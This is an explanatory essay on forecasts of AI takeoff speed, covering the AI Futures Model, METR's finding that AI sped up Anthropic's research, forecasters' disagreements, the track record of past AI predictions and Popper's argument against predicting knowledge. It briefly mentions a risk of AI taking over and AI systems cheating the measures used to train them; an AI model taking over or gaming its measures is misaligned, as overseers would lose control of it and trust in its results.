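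METR's time horizons measure ability more directly, but forecasters who extend them have to choose where to stop. If a system can reliably do tasks that take a person 4 hours, and this horizon doubles every 4 months, the horizon will reach one working month, or about 170 hours, in just under two years. Reaching a hundred working years, or about 200,000 hours, will take more than five years. Kokotajlo said he didn't know whether replacing a laboratory's programmers would take a horizon of one month or a hundred years.

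Forecasters must also choose the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo prefers one that bends upward, because an AI that could do everything a person can would have no limit on the length of its tasks. With his other assumptions unchanged, switching to a plain exponential delayed the forecast date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about 4 months, gave a date of 2030.

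These calculations produce arrival dates, but they can't be used to predict how fast takeoff would be, because the trends were measured while people did most of the research and takeoff speed depends on what happens once they no longer do.

### Simulating AI research

The AI Futures Model combines the horizon trend with a simulation of a leading AI company. Its inputs include the company's computing power and human workforce, how fast both will grow, and how much adding researchers helps when computing power for experiments is short. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up software research. The model simulates this feedback loop through a series of milestones.

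| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace all of the company's programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do all AI research, with judgement as good as the top human researcher's |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks |

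The simulation forecasts when the automated coder will arrive mainly by extending the trend in time horizons. After that point, faster coding helps less and less, because programs are ready before there is computing power to run the experiments. Progress then depends on how well researchers choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, and a researcher with more of it makes more progress with the same chips.

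Research taste can create its own feedback loop, because AI with better taste finds improvements that give the next AI even better taste. The loop accelerates only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project measures this by comparing how long AI takes to double the speed of software research with how long the previous doubling took.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. Ten doublings take about 13 months if each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, roughly as assumed for *AI 2027*, but more than eight years if each takes 1.2 times as long. The median ratio in the AI Futures Model is 1.2, so in a typical simulation better taste alone does not cause an explosion. Doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*. Takeoff in the full model is somewhat faster than these ratios suggest, because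 the company also keeps buying chips.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, published its results using his own settings. AI went from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year in 26% of simulations and in under three years in 43%. His personal estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and because laboratories with plenty of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Even Lifland, who took rapid takeoff very seriously, gave a 40% chance that the transition would take more than three years or not happen at all.

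The results are sensitive to choices that data can't yet settle. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's settings are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its previous model, built for *AI 2027*, had forecast that a milestone similar to the automated coder would arrive about five years sooner. About two years of that difference came from correcting how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns. Another year came from accounting for the computing power that experiments need, and two more came from revised estimates of time horizons, chips and staff. Little of the difference came from new measurements.

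In the model, earlier arrival also tends to go with faster takeoff. Simulations in which coding is automated by 2027 are about twice as likely as the average simulation to have feedback as strong as in *AI 2027*, because the same settings speed up AI progress both before and after coding is automated. Kokotajlo was unsure that this link is real, because if full automation came late, companies would have far more chips by then and takeoff could be extremely fast.

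In December 2025, he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates, and he expected little evidence about takeoff speed to emerge over the following year.

### The November 2026 update

METR's assessment of Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their forecasts within days. On 10 November, their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This is roughly the result of attributing to AI 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9. In August, even the group's most aggressive settings, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November.

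They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on the speed of research | July or December 2027 |
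| Keep only the simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 |

The group concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Its members put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The second forecast is nearly as early as the first, so they must think the two milestones are quite likely to be less than a year apart.

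The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks because they all depend on evidence from Anthropic about the same recent acceleration. If METR overestimated that acceleration, they would all be wrong in the same direction. Ord, for example, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic is progressing 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7.

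The earliest date has another weakness. The model gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened, so it may have left out something important. Keeping only the simulations that got it right selects for unusual settings but doesn't fix the omission. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods give later dates, which may be a better guide, but the one that extends research taste is a simplified version of the same model, so it isn't independent of it.

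### Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz

Paul Christiano's forecast drew attention partly because he had long argued for a gradual takeoff. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview by Patel (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down, and put the risk of AI taking over in that year at "more like" 10% than 1%. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, two developments in the previous two months had changed his mind: how well AI had done at research in mathematics and computer science, and evidence from METR and Anthropic that progress had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and limited computing power.

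Christiano now thinks the world could get ten years of AI progress in a single year. But his concern doesn't depend entirely on such an intelligence explosion. In a lecture reported by BetaKit, he argued that if AI keeps improving as it has since 2018, billions of AI systems could outperform the best humans at everything within four years. By this reasoning, superintelligence could arrive without an intelligence explosion, and an explosion would bring it a few years sooner.

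Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

His main argument is a comparison with mathematics. In 2024, AI could barely solve problems from school competitions, and by autumn 2026 it was solving famous open problems. It did this mostly by persisting and connecting ideas from different fields, without inventing major new theories. Mathematicians see that as a serious limitation, because they want to understand their subject as well as settle questions. AI companies care much less about theory. If a new training method works, they can use it without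 knowing why.

Patel thinks many discoveries of this kind remain in AI research. His example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Researchers had already worked on attention, the transformer's central technique. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have combined the pieces two years earlier. A tireless system that knew the whole literature might find many such combinations.

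The comparison's weak point is that checking a formal proof takes little computing power, whereas testing a training method takes a lot. Christiano concedes this, calling the field messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but he replies that companies are also investing far more money and attention in automating AI research.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers critics, including a reader who used AI at work every day but saw nothing like the progress he had described. Patel largely agreed, saying that current systems are worse than people at almost everything. But he claims that progress in one narrow field, AI research, would produce systems that are better in every area. He expects this to bring as much improvement in a single year as there was between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026.

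Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel suggested several measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argued that good learning methods tend to transfer to other tasks. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also proved useful for generating images.

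Wu also thought Patel was too quick to assume that AI could produce the data it needs. He replied with a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. In the first stage of training, better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without being experts in other subjects.

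This is a good answer for the first stage of training. It is weaker for skills such as managing a project or treating a patient, because they are hard to score and useful examples may have to come from people who do the work. Patel's measures could therefore show rapid progress before AI became reliable at the jobs his reader had in mind.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If companies did nothing to slow down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration shift the date a lot, so plans should work whether or not 2027 is the decisive year.

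His own views had changed little. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that METR had confirmed what AI companies were already saying and what their published results suggested. He argued that anyone who needed METR to convince them should have changed their mind months earlier. This is fair if the companies' statements were reliable, but outsiders had good reason to give METR more weight, since companies have a commercial interest in how fast they appear to be moving.

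### The case for a slower takeoff

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible but thinks the evidence for a rapid one is too weak. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), he put the chance of it happening over the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

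He thinks researchers haven't shown a specific step in the argument, that AI could make itself more efficient by many factors of ten with a roughly fixed supply of chips and real-world data. His earlier work on chess programs also put the returns to research slightly below 1, though that estimate was uncertain.

Erdil still expects rapid progress by ordinary standards. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance of superintelligence within three years would be reason to prepare for it.

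Naam's criticism applies to an earlier part of the forecasts, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. According to projections based on test scores, AI will complete tasks by 2027 that would take a person years, but in the data from OpenAI and Google, AI is reliable only on real tasks that take minutes. If success on real tasks is what counts, a superhuman AI researcher is further away than the November forecasts suggest. Takeoff would then start later, but we still wouldn't know how fast it would be.

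The shortest forecasts are unusual even among people who worry about AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the idea that AI could overthrow a government within six months as an outlier, and reports that most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. It also quotes a sceptic who thought METR's published evidence "is missing too much" to support such a large change of view. The complaint is reasonable, given how much Anthropic redacted.

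### Differences over dates

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, by the panel's definition | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
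| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |

Different definitions explain part of this spread. A superhuman AI researcher could exist inside one laboratory without being able to do an accountant's job. The panel's definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale, affordable and better than most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. Forecasts based on less demanding definitions give earlier dates. In late 2025, the AI Futures Project cited combined forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two public prediction sites, that gave a 50%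 chance of AGI by 2030.

But different definitions can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. If AI took over AI research in 2027 and then improved as fast as Kokotajlo expects, it would soon meet the panel's definition too. So the typical panellist must have doubted that AI would take over research so early, or that a rapid takeoff would follow.

### Differences over speed

| Forecaster | Speed of progress | Estimated chance |
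|---|---|---|
| Experts in the METR pilot, 2025 | Six years' growth in effective compute within two years | 20% before 2029 |
| Superforecasters in the METR pilot, 2025 | Six years' growth in effective compute within two years | 8% before 2029 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Technology advancing over ten times as fast within five years, if AI does nearly all research | At least about even, according to just over half |
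| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Over three years of AI progress in under one, in a software intelligence explosion | About 60% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder to superintelligence in under a year | 30% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Roughly ten years of AI progress in six months | 10–20% within three years |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Roughly ten years of AI progress in six months | Over 50% within three years |

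Some of these percentages assume that AI has already taken over research, while others include the chance that it won't do so in time. Suppose two people both give a 60% chance that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2029. If one gives an 80% chance of a rapid takeoff after that and the other gives 25%, their overall estimates are 48% and 15%. This difference comes entirely from what they expect after automation, and it is close to the gap between Kokotajlo and Erdil.

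Returns to research are central to that disagreement. Yet in the AI Futures Project's own median simulation from December 2025, research taste improved too slowly to cause an explosion by itself. The project's forecasts were faster than Erdil's partly because it expected companies to keep adding chips, and partly because it gave more weight to the possibility of strong feedback. METR's evidence then persuaded the project's members that AI was helping more than their model had allowed, but that effect was seen while people still directed the research, so it is only indirect evidence about returns after they stop.

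Computing power and data are the other main points of dispute. Erdil thinks they may limit the progress that better software can bring. Christiano and Patel think AI will find enough improvements despite those limits. They take the recent advances in mathematics as a sign of how quickly it could find them, though neither they nor Erdil have seen AI research run without people.

The answers also depend on who is asked. People who build takeoff models know the arguments best, but people are more likely to choose that work if they find a rapid takeoff plausible. Mother Jones notes that AI safety is a small, close-knit world, so similar forecasts from within it are not independent confirmation. Superforecasters have better general forecasting records and less reason to favour one answer, but many have spent much less time on AI research.

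All the surveys in these tables came before METR's assessment, and the individual forecasts from November 2026 came after it, so some members of the spring panel might now give earlier dates.

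## How accurate have past forecasts of AI progress been?

In 1965, Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985, they could do very little of that work. In 1958, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39.

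Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) studied how people arrive at such forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI*. Of the predictions they examined, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet come. Many forecasters relied on their own judgement. Armstrong and Sotala doubted that this could work, because people learn to judge well by making many predictions and soon finding out the results, as weather forecasters do every day. Simon had to wait twenty years to find out whether his forecast was right.

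They also reported that experts' predicted dates were no different from those of non-experts. Katja Grace later found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet column, and they agreed with her. Their study is a reason to distrust long-range dates, but it doesn't show that experts know nothing useful.

Since 2022, forecasters have made many predictions that could be checked within a few years.

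### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares those answers with the forecasts and finds that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress.

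| What AI achieved | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

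The experts did better here, though perhaps only because they tend to expect more progress in their own fields. Climate experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was about 0.01 million. Experts also expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall more steeply than superforecasters did, and were less accurate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

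Neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the medians still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

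### The 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to predict where AI would be by the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most participants came through X and AI Digest's newsletter. The group expected rapid change, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

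| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; a human expert's standard is 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 72% with OpenAI's new o3 model | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
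| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The RE-Bench result may be too low, though, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. Other new models might have done better. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but a later correction raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error. Progress on Cybench was much faster than expected. Some participants had not extrapolated the trend in its scores, and others thought companies would be reluctant to report scores that made their models look dangerous.

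The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which participants had thought only 30% likely. Many had argued that AI would struggle to invent a truly new threat, but OpenAI's rules only required AI to give meaningful help to someone with basic training. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, during the year.

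The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

### AI 2027 after its first year

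AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the group's scenario. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months.

The figure depends heavily on how the predictions are combined. There were only 15, and seven were about computing power. To keep those seven from dominating, the project averaged each category first and got results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

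The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October, not June as predicted. METR's 80% time horizon was growing slightly faster (1.04 times the rate) than in a typical run of the project's forecasting model, but about a third slower (0.66 times the rate) than on the project's published graph, which contained an error.

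The group had also overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. It made this estimate before METR's trial found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down.

*AI 2027* wasn't exactly a forecast, either. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible while being very detailed, although each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. The scenario's overall dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing.

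In the scenario, takeoff spans 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved these dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The project revised its grades in July 2026, and by autumn AI's help with research may have caught up with the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, the group calculated from METR's assessment that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If better algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of progress, as Cotra assumed, AI must have made that part 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. On Ord's lower reading of the same evidence, AI made it only about 1.5 or 1.6 times as fast, which is still below the scenario's figure.

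### Consequences outside the laboratory

Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been too early more often than forecasts of its performance on tests. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a scenario of the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises as remarkably accurate. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, three years before he expected. But the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted didn't happen.

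Participants in the 2025 survey made a similar mistake about public opinion. Some expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a major public concern within the year, but the share of Americans who named technology as the top problem barely rose.

Revenue is an important exception. Companies and individuals were willing to pay for AI much sooner than the survey's participants expected, even though most American firms still didn't use it. Revenue can grow before AI has wider effects because a few industries, such as software, can buy a great deal of AI while the rest of the economy changes little.

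Some forecasts about ability were too bold as well. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. None did, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If the solution is correct, the forecast was too early but still closer than one that put the event decades away.

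### Dates that moved earlier and later

Forecasts of general AI can't be graded yet, but we can see how much they have moved. Early in 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in the early 2040s. By that summer, after several impressive new models came out, their median was about 2028. It later moved earlier, to 2026 or 2027, but by July 2026 it had moved back to August 2028.

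A more demanding Metaculus question requires a system that can also do physical tasks such as assembling a model car. Its median moved from about 2031 in early 2025 to about 2033 by the end of the year, then to October 2032 by July 2026. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later during 2025, then moved them earlier in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Forecasts should change with new information, but the medians moved by more than a decade within months and then partly moved back, which suggests that the earlier ones were far less certain than a single date implies.

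One wrong number can cause a large error in a forecast. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might transform the world by comparing the computing power it would need with estimates for the human brain. Her median was around 2050. Scott Alexander's retrospective, quoted in a reader comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, finds that she predicted spending and the price of computing well. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a gain of less than fourfold, while 200% a year compounds to more than 240-fold.

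Cotra had relied mainly on the efficiency of image recognition, an easier problem on which researchers had already found many of the improvements. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests another explanation, that social pressure may have favoured a reasonable-sounding date. A forecaster who corrected the efficiency estimate might then have adjusted other numbers to compensate, so better data alone might not have fixed the forecast.

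### Who expected the acceleration of 2026?

In April 2025, *AI 2027* predicted a speedup fairly close to the one METR later reported. The AI Futures Project then moved away from that prediction, and by August 2026 it thought a speedup that large was very unlikely by November. The project was responding to evidence, including METR's trial of programmers, but that evidence came from much weaker models.

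Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* also raised the possibility that the fast growth of the previous two years was an aberration.

Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and published new forecasts on 14 January 2026. Despite her good result in 2025, she wrote within weeks in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her new forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

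In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours recommended watching Anthropic's version of the ECI most closely for signs of acceleration, because he thought coding by AI agents mattered most for starting a feedback loop. METR later used the same index.

According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt's own writing broadly supports this, although his views changed during the year.

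In September 2025, he estimated that AI would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast by around the end of 2026. A simple model he published with this estimate gave 1.15 times by then and 1.3 times by September 2027, which may be where the range comes from. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that the speedup was already 1.15 or 1.2 times at the start of April 2026. So by his own estimates, the speedup had passed the level he expected for the end of the year about nine months early.

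He started his April estimate from engineering, where he thought AI tools were worth as much as working 1.6 times as fast. As in Cotra's calculation, the effect on overall progress was much smaller. He distrusted higher reports from staff. If asked how long their current work would take without AI, someone might honestly say 3 to 20 times as long, but they may have taken on that work only because AI made it easy. A better question is how much faster they would have to work without AI to be willing to give it up.

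He had also stopped expecting 2026 to be slower than 2025. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains that AI had completed software projects that would take people months, when it could easily check its own work. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long. He nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, to just under 30%.

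The doubling of progress that METR found includes causes other than AI, so comparing it with Greenblatt's range would be unfair. AI's own contribution, a factor of about 1.7, is still well above his range. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that the total falls from 2 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which would put AI's effect at about 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. His forecast was probably too low, though the evidence doesn't rule out that he was right.

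Anthropic may have made the opposite mistake. Redwood Research quotes the company's March 2025 forecast that AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. According to METR, Claude still needed people for the most important parts of AI research in October 2026. Anthropic's date hasn't quite passed, but the forecast looks too early.

### Do good forecasts of test scores help with takeoff?

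Forecasts of takeoff speed can't be graded yet, because no takeoff has happened. The forecasts that can be graded cover a period in which people still direct AI research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* lists the speedups that AI 2027's forecasting model assumed. AI would make research between 1.05 and 1.6 times as fast once it had mastered RE-Bench, 5 times as fast once it could replace programmers, and 2,000 times as fast once it was superintelligent. METR's evidence bears on the low end of that range, while the speed of takeoff depends on the rest.

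Forecasting test scores is also a different skill from forecasting takeoff. In the 2022 tournament, extrapolating the trend in scores worked at least as well as the participants' combined judgement. Extrapolation helps while the trend lasts, but forecasters of takeoff have to judge whether the trend will change once AI does the research.

So far, accuracy on short-term questions hasn't shown whose long-term views are right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted higher test scores than other respondents did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Erdil's disagreement is largely about how much test scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI. They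 could therefore both predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about takeoff.

The choice of questions also affects how accurate past forecasts look. Organisers need questions with clear answers, so they tend to ask about test scores, and they pick tests where models can still improve. Companies then work to raise those scores. Results on such tests may be a poor guide to how well models do messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run. People also remember forecasts selectively. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario became well known because so much of it came true, and other scenarios from that year may have failed without anyone checking them.

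Forecasts can also fail together because they depend on the same thing. A better language model usually scores higher on every test, so the superforecasters' errors on the four AI results in the 2022 tournament may reflect one mistake about language models rather than four separate ones. Suppose one person had given the superforecasters' probabilities for all four results. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000. If the other three always occurred whenever the least likely one did, the chance would have been 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters were badly wrong even under the second assumption.

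The five tests in the 2025 survey measure overlapping abilities, so accurate forecasts on several of them are not fully independent successes. The survey also covers only one year, and a forecaster could have been right about the overall pace of progress that year by luck.

More results from the 2022 tournament will arrive in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. If takeoff begins in 2027 or 2028, as some forecasters now expect, those results will come too late to help anyone decide which forecasters to believe.

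## Can the pace of technological change be predicted at all?

Forecasters may have a mixed record because they need better methods, or because no method can predict technological change. The philosopher Karl Popper came close to the second view in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories such as Marxism, whose supporters claimed to have found laws of history that let them predict the future.

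### Popper's argument

Popper's argument has five steps, as McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works like theoretical physics.
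5. So historicism, the search for such a theory, fails.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper argues for this step by saying that anyone who knew today what we will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. For example, anyone who could fully describe the transistor in 1900 would have invented it. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to lead to mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

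Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a logical proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains that he separately developed a proof meant to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. He also accepted that economists can predict what will happen under certain conditions. His argument applies to history only to the extent that new knowledge affects history, but new knowledge affects technology more than it affects almost anything else.

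According to a Times Higher Education review, the physicist David Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) distinguishes prediction, which rests on present knowledge, from prophecy, which ignores the knowledge that people have yet to create. Zender's notes on the book quote Deutsch's claim that when new knowledge will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation can predict it "or the probability of an outcome". People in 1900 had never thought of the internet, so they did not consider it unlikely. By Deutsch's standard, giving superintelligence a one-in-three chance within a year is as much a prophecy as being certain of it.

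Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things we don't know yet, then we don't know them, but that doesn't show how many there are or that we can't guess some of them. Around 1900, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. The article still considers unforeseen discoveries likely to shape the future, because they have so often shaped the past. That seems right, but it makes Popper's second step a generalisation from experience, and experience might also show that some parts of technological change are predictable.

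### Predicting how fast without predicting what

An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, Gordon Moore could predict in 1975 that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years without knowing which inventions would make this possible. He only had to assume that engineers would keep finding improvements at about the same rate.

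Forecasts of technology can concern at least four different things.

| What the forecast is about | An example from computer chips |
|---|---|
| Rate | The number of transistors on a chip will double every two years |
| Timing | A chip will have a billion transistors by 2008 |
| Content | Engineers will print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light |
| Consequences | Billions of people will carry the internet in their pockets |

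If you know the rate of change, you can estimate the timing. Doubling the 2,300 transistors of Intel's 1971 microprocessor every two years gives a billion in about 2008, and Intel passed a billion in 2006. Nobody could have worked out the other two examples from the rate.

Popper's argument and Vinge's claim that we can't see past the arrival of greater intelligence are both strongest against forecasts of content. Popper's argument also works well against forecasts of consequences, which depend on what else people learn. It affects forecasts of rate and timing only when a discovery changes the rate, and we have to look at past technologies to see how often that happens.

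Forecasts can also affect what they predict. McDonough points out that Marx's books showed capitalists the weaknesses of their system, so they could try to prevent the revolution he predicted. Moore's law had the opposite effect, because chip companies planned their research to meet it. A forecast of rapid AI progress could persuade companies to invest more, or governments to slow them down.

### Changes that nobody intended

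The historian Ada Palmer objects to teleological histories, which treat the past as steps towards a fixed destination. Kurzweil's story of evolution speeding up until it reaches the singularity is an example. In *Prof. Ada Palmer on Pandemics, Progress, History, Teleology and the Singularity*, Palmer told Danaylov (2020) that such stories hide how much change comes from people who "didn't intend that change to happen".

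Her example in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* is the fourteenth-century Italian scholar Petrarch. After surviving the Black Death, he wanted Europe's rulers to grow up reading what the young Cicero had read, hoping they would put the state before their own families. His followers collected ancient manuscripts and built libraries, but the princes they educated fought even worse wars than before.

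The libraries had a different effect. One rediscovered work was a poem by the Roman writer Lucretius, who thought everything was made of atoms. At first only about two dozen people could read it, but by 1600 printers had published 30 editions, enough for about 30,000 readers. Some were medical students, who began to wonder whether atoms could explain disease. Palmer traces a long path from that question to germ theory and a cure for the plague.

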